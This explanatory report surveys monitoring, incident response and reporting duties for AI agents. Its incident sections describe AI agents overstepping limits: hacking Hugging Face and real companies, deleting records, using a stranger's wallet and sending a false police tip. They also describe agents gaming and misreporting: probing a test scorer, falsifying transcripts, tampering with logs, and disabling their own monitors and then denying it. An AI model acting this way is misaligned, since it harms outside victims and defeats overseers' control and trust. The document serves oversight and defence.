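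Cyber skills seem to spread more slowly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber capability, which would move the date to March or early April. AISI's estimate is four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The general figure is also disputed. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even an eight-month lag would only move the date to early May.

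AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities spread without the same safeguards. This helps only if security fixes reach users quickly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

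Developers must take other measures before publication, because they can't recall downloaded weights. They can test the model for dangerous capabilities and remove hazardous material from the training data, though further training may undo the benefit. Companies that host open-weight models for customers can monitor those customers. None of these measures covers a private copy whose owner has trained away its refusals. Licences may forbid harmful uses, but a participant in NIST's workshops said many organisations don't check for violations. The White House's voluntary review of certain frontier models for cyber risk reportedly excludes open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

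Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, defends openness on the grounds that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case shows that defenders benefit from open models, but one case can't establish that they benefit more than attackers do.

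### Customers whose data the developer doesn't keep

OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps their prompts and the model's responses out of those logs. Banks and hospitals often want this. Automated checks can still examine each request as it passes, but they can't compare it with earlier ones.

Comparing requests with one another is sometimes the only way to spot an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. If each variation has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95 per cent ($1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$). A check that examines one request at a time has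 no information about the other 299.

Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, even for customers who had zero retention. It allowed staff to read conversations only through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and recorded every access in a log that reviewers couldn't alter. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in its risk report that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success".

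OpenAI took the opposite position in August and kept zero data retention. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a new system, Private Safety Processing, in which the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related requests. If it finds one, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets only the category and severity.

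Anthropic soon moved towards a similar design. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, describes a system that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts and review the flags themselves. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models with zero retention, so the gap that the June rule was meant to close stayed open for them. A public beta followed in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Customers must still keep the data for 30 days. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the cloud service runs Anthropic's software on the stored data in occasional 15-minute scans. Anthropic receives an alert but can't open the data behind it.

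Both systems work well for an honest customer with a stolen password or a misbehaving agent, because the alert goes to someone who wants to act on it. They are much weaker when the customer is the wrongdoer. The developer then knows only the type and severity of the flagged activity, and must decide whether to cut off a paying customer without seeing the evidence. That decision is hard because most alerts for rare harms are false. OpenAI reserves the right to end zero retention for a customer to investigate severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content. But it promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would warn a dishonest one.

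Neither company says in its announcement whether the software can compare data held by different customers. If it can't, the fraud against 200 shops would still look like 200 separate incidents. Zero retention also covers only part of an agent's work. OpenAI warns that data an agent sends to an outside tool server falls under that server's own retention policy, so the delivery firm might keep data for years even though the developer never stored it. Visibility may shrink further because OpenAI is also testing private inference, which Metz describes as hiding prompts and responses from the company even during processing. Any safety check would then presumably have to run inside the same sealed environment.

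### Agents that call agents from other companies

The delivery firm might replace its booking tool with its own agent. That agent might pass the job to a haulier's agent, which then picks a mapping service. If a stranger ends up with the customer's address, each company's log may show only a valid request from a known partner.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) gives a similar example in which Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, and B uses a third-party skill that retrieves sensitive data. The log records B's request but not that A started the task or that B's software chose the skill at run time. The paper proposes measuring attribution completeness, the share of actions for which investigators can recover the whole chain of responsibility, and attribution chain depth, how far back they can trace on average. Completeness tends to fall as chains get longer. If investigators can trace each handover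 90 per cent of the time, independently, they will recover a chain of five handovers only 59 per cent of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$).

Many organisations can't trace even their own agents' actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 per cent of respondents could trace agent actions to a responsible person in all their environments. Strata sells identity software, so it has an interest in a low number, and the paper qualifies the figure with "if representative".

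The usual proposal is to join the logs that different organisations hold. In the scheme of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each organisation keeps and signs its own part of the record, and a shared identity system lets an auditor match the parts. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) specifies that each handover should record the task and its constraints, the receiving agent's authority, and which agent produced which part of the result. It claims that attribution gets harder as chains lengthen and branch, and that attribution is "structurally impossible" without a shared protocol. Both claims are theoretical, and the second seems too strong, because investigators with access to every company's records can often match events by time and amount, though less reliably.

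*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a more detailed design, the Verified Execution Trace. Each agent signs what it receives, delegates and returns. These signatures can reveal altered messages and impersonated agents, but they don't show how separate messages fit together, so the protocol also cryptographically links each task to the one it came from. The protocol returns the complete trace when the task ends, and a third-party auditor can search it for attacks that no single agent could have noticed.

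By then the address has already leaked, so the trace is more useful for assigning blame and repairing the damage than for prevention. The trace also depends on every company taking part. If the haulier's agent asks an outside service for help without recording it, the signed trace will still look complete, for the same reason that a hash chain can't reveal an action nobody logged. Companies may also refuse to take part because a full trace would show the shop which subcontractors the delivery firm uses.

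### Outsiders who see traffic but not its origin

The person who gets the scam call has the least information and the most to lose. A website owner knows slightly more. If 5,000 unusual requests arrive in an hour, the owner can see their addresses and times, and may learn that they came from a large cloud company. But the owner can't tell whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent sent them, or on whose behalf.

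Agent identifiers would help when operators want their agents to be recognised. Marks hidden in AI-written text are less dependable, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that hostile users can easily remove them. The other approach is to trace the activity back to its source. The website owner reports the addresses and times to the cloud host, the host finds the account, and the account holder checks its harness log. Each step needs someone who has kept the records and is willing to check them. Participants in the NIST workshops didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and research cited in the NIST report found no central body to receive such reports.

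Investigators may also fail to trace an agent to the person running it. If someone runs an open-weight model at home and sends its traffic through a stranger's hacked computer, the trail will lead to the stranger. Detailed reports also carry a risk for innocent users, since times and activities may be enough to identify someone the reports don't name.

### NIST's account of the gaps

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026) is the broadest survey of these problems. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside specialists and a larger one with 157 attendees. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the report divides monitoring into six categories. The table applies these categories to the support agent.

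| Category | Question for the shop | Difficulties the report lists |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the agent still answer correctly? | Performance drifts, and there are few reliable answers to check against |
| Operational | Does the service stay up and keep its records? | Logs lie scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | Do customers and staff understand what it does? | Little research on how people and AI systems affect each other |
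| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | A model may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow the law and other rules? | Rules keep changing, and few organisations track breaches of their terms |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to people in general? | Harm may be spread too thinly to show up in any single case |

When an agent exceeds its permissions with no attacker involved, the failure doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories. The security category covers attacks and misuse, and the functionality category covers only whether the system works as intended, so a company that gives each category to a different team could have no team responsible for this failure.

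Some problems affect all six categories. Participants wanted trusted standards and complained that it was often unclear what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. The report describes information sharing as immature, with developers unaware of how people use their models unless a deployer tells them. Employees also use AI services on personal accounts that their employer can't see. Incentives favour speed, and a company gains little by reporting its own incidents. Monitoring long agent tasks takes a lot of computing power, and qualified staff are hard to find. Suppliers also release new features faster than customers can decide how to monitor them, which the report treats as a separate problem.

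The report records what experts said and doesn't measure how common or serious each problem is. Its literature search stopped in June 2025, before most of the agent incidents and monitoring systems of 2026. NIST presented it as a map for further research. In its 9 March announcement, *New Report*, NIST said it was still evaluating how best to support the people who do the monitoring.

Later work has answered some of the report's open questions, at least in part.

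The Singapore Consensus assigns logging duties. In practice, the new retention systems also divide monitoring between the developer, who supplies the detector, and the customer, who investigates. Nobody is responsible for monitoring agents that run on private copies of open-weight models or across chains of companies.

Participants asked whether existing monitoring metrics were enough and whether monitoring should depend on risk. For agents, the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues supports reading whole trajectories and adds the timing of alerts as a metric. Claude Code's monitor already varies its checks by risk. There is still no agreed set of metrics.

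OpenAI's data on how behaviour varies during deployment support testing on fixed dates, but don't show how often to test. Thirty days' retention is not always long enough, because a patient attacker can spread a job over two months.

The report's questions were which methods carry over from testing to live use, and how to combine automated with human review. Replaying real conversations on a new model partly answers the first question, mainly for chats. On the second, Anthropic's study of its own coding product supports automatic checks on routine actions, leaving people to judge plans and alerts.

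### Analysing use without reading conversations

A developer can also study how people use its models without letting staff read individual conversations. *Clio* (2024) presents Anthropic's tool for this. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such tools, explains how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and extracts a short description, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions are to leave out anything that identifies a person.
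2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters, each with a summary.
3. Clusters with too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users disappear.
4. Another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, where 1 means that it contains direct identifiers such as names.

The result might be that 40,000 people asked about late furniture. The developer can use it to decide what to test and to see which uses are growing, without exposing anyone's order.

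The same steps can hide rare harm. If 30 conversations in a million involve a leaked customer file, they fall below a threshold of 50 even if they form their own cluster. A developer that analyses only one conversation in 20 would expect to see only 30 of 600 such cases, again below the threshold. An attacker's 500 conversations might also be hidden because they all come from one user. The developer could lower the thresholds for results that stay inside the company, though this would weaken privacy somewhat.

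If the tool extracts only the user's request, it records "customer asks about a delivery" whether the agent leaked a file or behaved properly, and no threshold can fix this. The developer would also have to extract the agent's actions, for example by asking whether it did anything the user hadn't requested. That requires the results of the agent's tool calls and a way to link its steps.

Clio can't establish what a user intended, and patterns found among one company's users may not hold for another's. Some privacy risk also remains. *Clio* acknowledges that identifying details could survive several stages if the safeguards fail together, and that a summary might reveal something sensitive about a small community without naming anyone in it. Anthropic says it audits these protections regularly. Aggregate analysis therefore works well for learning about common uses but poorly for catching a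 particular leak.

### How much data to share

Sharing information more widely would help in nearly every case above. A developer that could compare the 200 shops' records would find the fraud, and the delivery firm could warn its other customers once it knew that one agent had been hijacked. Without sharing, an attacker gains an advantage just by spreading the work across companies.

An agent's logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers often forbid sharing it too. Rao and colleagues cite trade secrets and fear of legal liability as further reasons companies withhold information, and one workshop participant said that some parties have incentives to withhold information that would be useful to society but embarrassing to them. Trade secrecy can be a fair reason to protect a harness design or a supplier list, but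 it is a much weaker reason to conceal that an agent leaked a file.

Surveillance is the more serious objection. Pooling many companies' logs would increase the risks of theft and government misuse that each log already carries. The pool would also cover honest deployers first, because criminals would run private copies of open-weight models instead of joining.

Most of the benefit doesn't require sharing the full text. The first shop can warn the other 199 by sending the fraudster's address, the wording of the planted instruction and the time of the attack, without the customer's file. Such warnings take little effort and expose little, so companies should share them widely. Full trajectories should stay where they are until someone investigates a particular event. This arrangement will miss attackers who change their wording and address for every shop. Catching them would take broader access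 to content, which is easier to justify for models that can do serious damage than for agents that do low-risk work such as tracking sofas.

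## Stopping an agent, investigating and reporting

When an agent takes an out-of-scope action, its operator has to stop it, find out what it did and tell the people it affected. Several organisations had to do this in 2026. Most of the incidents they disclosed happened in tests, often with some of the model's safeguards switched off, but many still affected outsiders.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

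OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during internal cyber-security evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. The sandboxes failed to keep the agents off the internet or apart from one another. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that some 700 took part in the attack. These figures come from METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent six days at OpenAI without payment and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

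Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains how the company found out. After an internal investigation, it asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. OpenAI (2026) announced its role the next day.

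OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* adds that the behaviour first appeared in the company's research environment more than two months before the Hugging Face breach.

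OpenAI's remedies include tighter network controls across its research, regular automated security tests, monitoring of chains of thought and a central process for handling incidents. OpenAI also concludes in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The independent review covers the missed warnings less fully, because OpenAI asked METR and its partner, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

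### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its test records and stopped all cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, left the connection open. The prompts also did not limit where the models could look for the hidden information they had to find.

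Opus 4.7 reached one company's database. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and then used credentials from one of those systems to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the activity.

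In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found tests with internet access that its first search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe. In its September account, Anthropic also said that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which it had mentioned in its July account.

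### AISI, the Medicare portal and later disclosures

The UK's AISI reported an incident of its own on 4 August. It had deliberately given agents live internet access without telling them how they were allowed to use it. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5, running without its cyber safeguards.

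An incident involving a Medicare portal took much longer to reach the authorities. The government received a report on 10 September, 84 days after the access on 18 June. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, cites such delays to argue that official guidance gives too little protection to the organisations affected.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen websites. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. Anthropic ended the automated test and added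 a validation step for future tests.

OpenAI has also kept adding cases to its public list of incidents. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, citing Fortune, describes four from June, three of which the company found only in August or September. In one, a model used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something it needed. In another, a model that was supposed to look up public information changed an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. The list had by then reached 19 incidents, most of them from May or June.

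### How long discovery and notification took

The table compares the cases with known dates. Where a source gives only the month, the range covers the earliest and latest possible days.

| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Affected party or government told | Days to discovery | Days to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | 9 | None needed |
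| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | 27 July | 85–114 | 88–117 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 182–242 | 182–251 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | At most 84 | 84 |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 | 81 |

Anthropic notified outsiders three days after finding the first incidents and nine days after finding the police tip. Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered them. Philadelphia's police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

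A developer can't rely on victims to report intrusions, since Hugging Face is the only one in the table known to have noticed an intrusion by itself. Searching old records works, but it is slow and expensive. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* doubts that many other developers could search on Anthropic's scale, and notes that even Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January. The true delays may be longer, because the table contains only incidents that somebody eventually found.

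### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of agents. The agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" because an executive order now requires that term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices, which National Law Review summarises, fall into five stages.

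| Stage | Practices | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Limit access, expect agents to find any misconfiguration, build ways to stop them fast, and hold drills |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Monitor the model, harness, machine and network, and keep the monitors out of the agents' reach |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserve evidence, shut down the affected tasks, pause similar agents and revoke credentials |
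| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from verified copies, and restart only after checking that containment works |
| Report | 8 to 10 | Notify affected parties and the government, and publish details where appropriate |

In the preparation stage, operators should look especially for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the level of risk before a run starts. The detection stage includes planting canaries, which are decoys that only an agent exceeding its limits would touch. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, but deployers can use them too.

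The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, but they must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss stops short of this but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The AI system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cyber-security incident, so an unauthorised payment can be a control incident even if no computer is breached.

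The word "implicit" matters in cases like Anthropic's, where the prompts never listed which systems were off limits. A definition without it might have excluded the break-ins, even though any reasonable reader would have understood that a simulated exercise did not authorise attacks on real companies.

### Prompt injection and the victims

Parnes, an executive at a security company, objects that the practices exclude prompt injection and neglect victims. The first objection is based on the word "uninstructed", which rules out anything an agent did at the direction of its operator or of "any adversarial source". If the purchasing agent pays a stranger because of an instruction hidden in an email, the payment is not a control incident. The same payment may be one if the agent made it because it misjudged its task, although the company loses the same amount either way.

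*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed in May that prompt injection be treated as an attack on AI, and malfunctions as harm caused by AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may follow this division when it updates its main incident guide, with one part on cyber-security incidents and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. NIST has set no deadline for the update. The distinction helps with repairs, since a hijacked agent needs better protection from planted text, while one that misjudged its task may need a different model or clearer instructions.

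The distinction is much less useful in the first hour, when the company knows that money has gone missing but not why. Finding the cause may take days of reading the agent's records. A deployer should have one procedure for halting any out-of-scope action, whatever its cause, and classify the incident later.

The complaint about victims is only partly fair, because under the practices, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. But compliance is voluntary, and National Law Review's summary mentions no fixed number of days for notification. Organisations that don't run agents also need plans in case one compromises their systems. SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a company's plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including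 whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers.

### Containing a test run

In November, Australia issued *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests where agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with reduced safeguards. It does not cover agents in ordinary use. The guidance advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, give it short-lived credentials, and test their emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

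Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow more specific rules:

1. Run the test in a hardened sandbox without internet access by default. Allow a connection only to the model itself, keep the access keys outside, and check the configuration before every evaluation.
2. Before the evaluation, ask the model to look for a way out of the sandbox and to stop and report if it finds one. People should supervise this closely, without internet access and ideally inside another sandbox.
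3. Confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target is more likely to look elsewhere.
4. State what is in and out of scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet".
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout, and end any run that leaves the scope.

The wording of the fourth rule addresses a mistake in Anthropic's tests. The old prompt said "You do not have internet access", which was false, so a model that reached a real website had a reason to think the website was simulated. The fourth rule instead gives an instruction, which still makes sense if someone has left a connection open by accident.

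Anthropic's October disclosures support the Australian warning about prompts. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in one run Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submitting it. These instructions were clear, unlike those in the police case, which had a gap. In response, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

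Isolating a model makes a test less realistic and may hide how the model behaves on the open internet. Anthropic raises this problem without settling it. For a model that can break into companies' systems, it seems better to accept less realistic tests until the operator has shown that it can stop a run in time.

### Stopping the purchasing agent

Suppose a finance manager notices at two in the afternoon that the purchasing agent has paid two invoices from a supplier nobody has heard of. The company could respond in this order:

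1. **Halt.** The harness ends the agent's tasks and pauses other agents with the same model and settings. The bank holds any payments that haven't left.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The authorisation server cancels the agent's tokens and those of its helper agents. Staff also replace any other password or key that the agent could have read.
3. **Find copies and sub-agents.** Staff look for helpers, scheduled jobs, new accounts and rented machines that could continue the work or restart it.
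4. **Preserve evidence.** Before anyone cleans up, they copy the logs, the agent's memory and settings, and the state of its machine.
5. **Rebuild.** They set up the agent on a new machine from versions they know to be sound.
6. **Decide on restarting.** A senior manager reviews the repairs and records in writing which risks remain.

In conventional incident response, staff often start by disconnecting the infected computer. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop warned that this may not be enough for an agent, because it can reach many tools and connected services. If the company disconnects the purchasing agent's machine, a helper on another machine can keep paying invoices. The bank will still make a payment scheduled for Friday, and anyone with a copy of the agent's token can use it from elsewhere. The participants therefore wanted containment to be based on the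 agent's permissions rather than its machine. The company would go through the list of everything the purchasing agent was authorised to use and shut off access to each item.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, for example, ran in separate sandboxes, so shutting down one sandbox would have left about 1,199 agents and their message board running. In the OpenAI case with the 147,451 rows, also in 2026, the model kept its access to the organisation's system even after its changes had been undone, so undoing an agent's visible changes does not prove that it is gone.

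People may also be too slow to stop an agent. If an agent makes one tool call every ten seconds and a manager needs 20 minutes to read an alert and find the right switch, the agent makes 120 more calls before it is stopped. The October practices recommend shutting down affected tasks automatically, and having shutdown policies for monitor failures and tampering as well as misbehaviour.

Automatic shutdown can also cause harm. Stopping the purchasing agent by mistake delays payments to suppliers, which the company can put right, but stopping a hospital's scheduling agent may cause patients to miss treatment. Saul (2026), who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. He also recommends listing every account, key and delegated token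 an AI system uses. Without that list, the second and third steps above become guesswork.

An agent should also have a way to stop itself. In Anthropic's January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Most harnesses could offer a tool that ends the task and tells a person why. The tool would not stop an agent that was trying to continue, but it would be easy to add and might have helped in this case.

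### Evidence and reruns

Under the October practices, operators should keep the model's weights, the environment, the logs and the rejected tool calls, as far as they are needed for an investigation. The purchasing company cannot do this alone, because its supplier holds the weights and possibly the reasoning text. Participants in the NIST workshop wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to keep evidence. The company also has to suspend its own routine deletion at once, or it may lose the emails that explain the payment when they reach its 90-day limit.

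Investigators should be wary of records that the agents could access. METR found that 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident were falsified. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents also tried to tamper with logs while working out how to make the scorer accept their cheating. The October practices recommend having people verify the key facts and cross-checking with models from a different family.

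Rerunning an agent is a weak test of what happened, because its behaviour and surroundings change between runs. Suppose the purchasing agent would pay the false invoice in 20 per cent of reruns. Five reruns would all end without a payment about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), and an investigator might wrongly conclude that someone else made the payment. With twenty reruns, the chance of seeing no payment falls to about 1 per cent.

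Anthropic studied why its models had acted as they did by rerunning them many times from chosen points in the original transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence available to them. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 continued its attack despite clearer signs that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

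In July, Anthropic cited the internal research model's decision to stop its attack as a reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic later restarted the model from parts of the same transcript, it continued the attack in most runs, so its original decision may have been luck.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have inferred so much from what they wrote. An early report can reliably include which systems an agent entered and when, but it should leave the agent's motives open until someone has tested them.

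### Rebuilding and deciding on a restart

Before restarting an agent, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work, even if nobody has knowingly changed them. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that in early October two of OpenAI's coding agents switched off or weakened systems for detecting misbehaviour, and that one of them then denied it.

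The October practices also recommend replaying the incident against the new controls. Anthropic tested several of its own controls this way. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But a separate monitor that reads the chain of thought after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. An operator that tested only one of these controls could have seriously overestimated or underestimated its protection.

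A new model may reduce the risk without removing it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The scenario was built to provoke the behaviour, and the newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated. Even so, 30 per cent is too high to justify restarting such tests because of the new model alone. The network limits would have to work even if the model misbehaved.

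Incidents during training need extra care, because an agent may learn to avoid setting off a new monitor instead of learning to stay in its sandbox. The October practices call for "training-safe recovery", which means repairing the system without reinforcing the bad behaviour or making it harder to detect. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it adapted a monitor for this purpose. By the end of August it had resumed most training, but some environments stayed closed until people could review them.

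### Duties to report

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body. This definition excludes telling the victim or publishing a blog post, though a company may have to do all three. The main deadlines for AI developers and for organisations whose data an agent exposes are as follows.

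| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its voluntary code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; under the code, a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber-security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
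| EU General Data Protection Regulation | A breach of personal data that puts people at risk | 72 hours after the organisation responsible for the data becomes aware of it |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours |

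These rules may not cover the incidents of 2026. Under California's law, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and not if a test was designed to provoke it. The EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market, so it is doubtful whether the duty covers an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

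The 72-hour reporting deadline under data protection law applies to the organisation that holds the data, which will often be the agent's victim. If the victim never notices the intrusion and the developer takes three months to find it, the 72 hours don't start until the developer tells the victim.

US federal law has no equivalent general duty to report agents' out-of-scope actions, although ordinary cyber-security reporting rules may apply. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls.

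OpenAI has set itself deadlines for public disclosure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* reports that these are six business days for cases ready to publish and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases may take longer, particularly those involving third parties. That exception is understandable, since a company shouldn't publish a victim's weaknesses before the victim can fix them. But it means the cases that matter most to outsiders have no fixed deadline, so OpenAI would need a separate, much shorter one for telling the victim privately.

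Nearly all of these deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident. A developer with 15 days to report could have notified the government about the Medicare portal on 10 September and still met its deadline, if it discovered the access on or after 26 August. Shorter deadlines would not reduce the months before discovery, which made up most of the delay. Requiring developers to review the records of high-risk tests within, say, a week of each run would shorten that period, though it would cost them far more than sending a report.

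## Checking the claims of developers and deployers

Outsiders have to take most claims about security-by-design on trust. If a developer promised to review the records of its high-risk tests within a week, for example, they would have no way to confirm that it had. A company that wants to buy an AI purchasing agent sees the seller's documents and perhaps a demonstration. An auditor or regulator may see more, but still has to know what to ask for.

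| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What sellers often offer instead | A check that would expose the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited privileges | A full list of what the agent's credentials can open or change | A policy document that mentions least privilege | Use the agent's own credential to request a file it doesn't need |
| Complete logs | A match with records that somebody else keeps | A sample log that the seller picked | Take 50 payments from the bank's list and look for each one in the log |
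| Independent tests | A report that names the tester, version, harness, tools and failures | A system card for the underlying model, or a statement that a test took place | Ask the tester what it could not examine |
| Working monitors | Catch and false-alarm rates on cases the monitor's makers had not seen | A demonstration, or a replay of incidents the makers already knew | Insert harmful sessions without warning the staff who review alerts |
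| Tested shutdown | Records of drills, including the time until the agent's last action | A stop button in the manual | Halt an agent that has a helper and a scheduled job, and see what still runs the next day |

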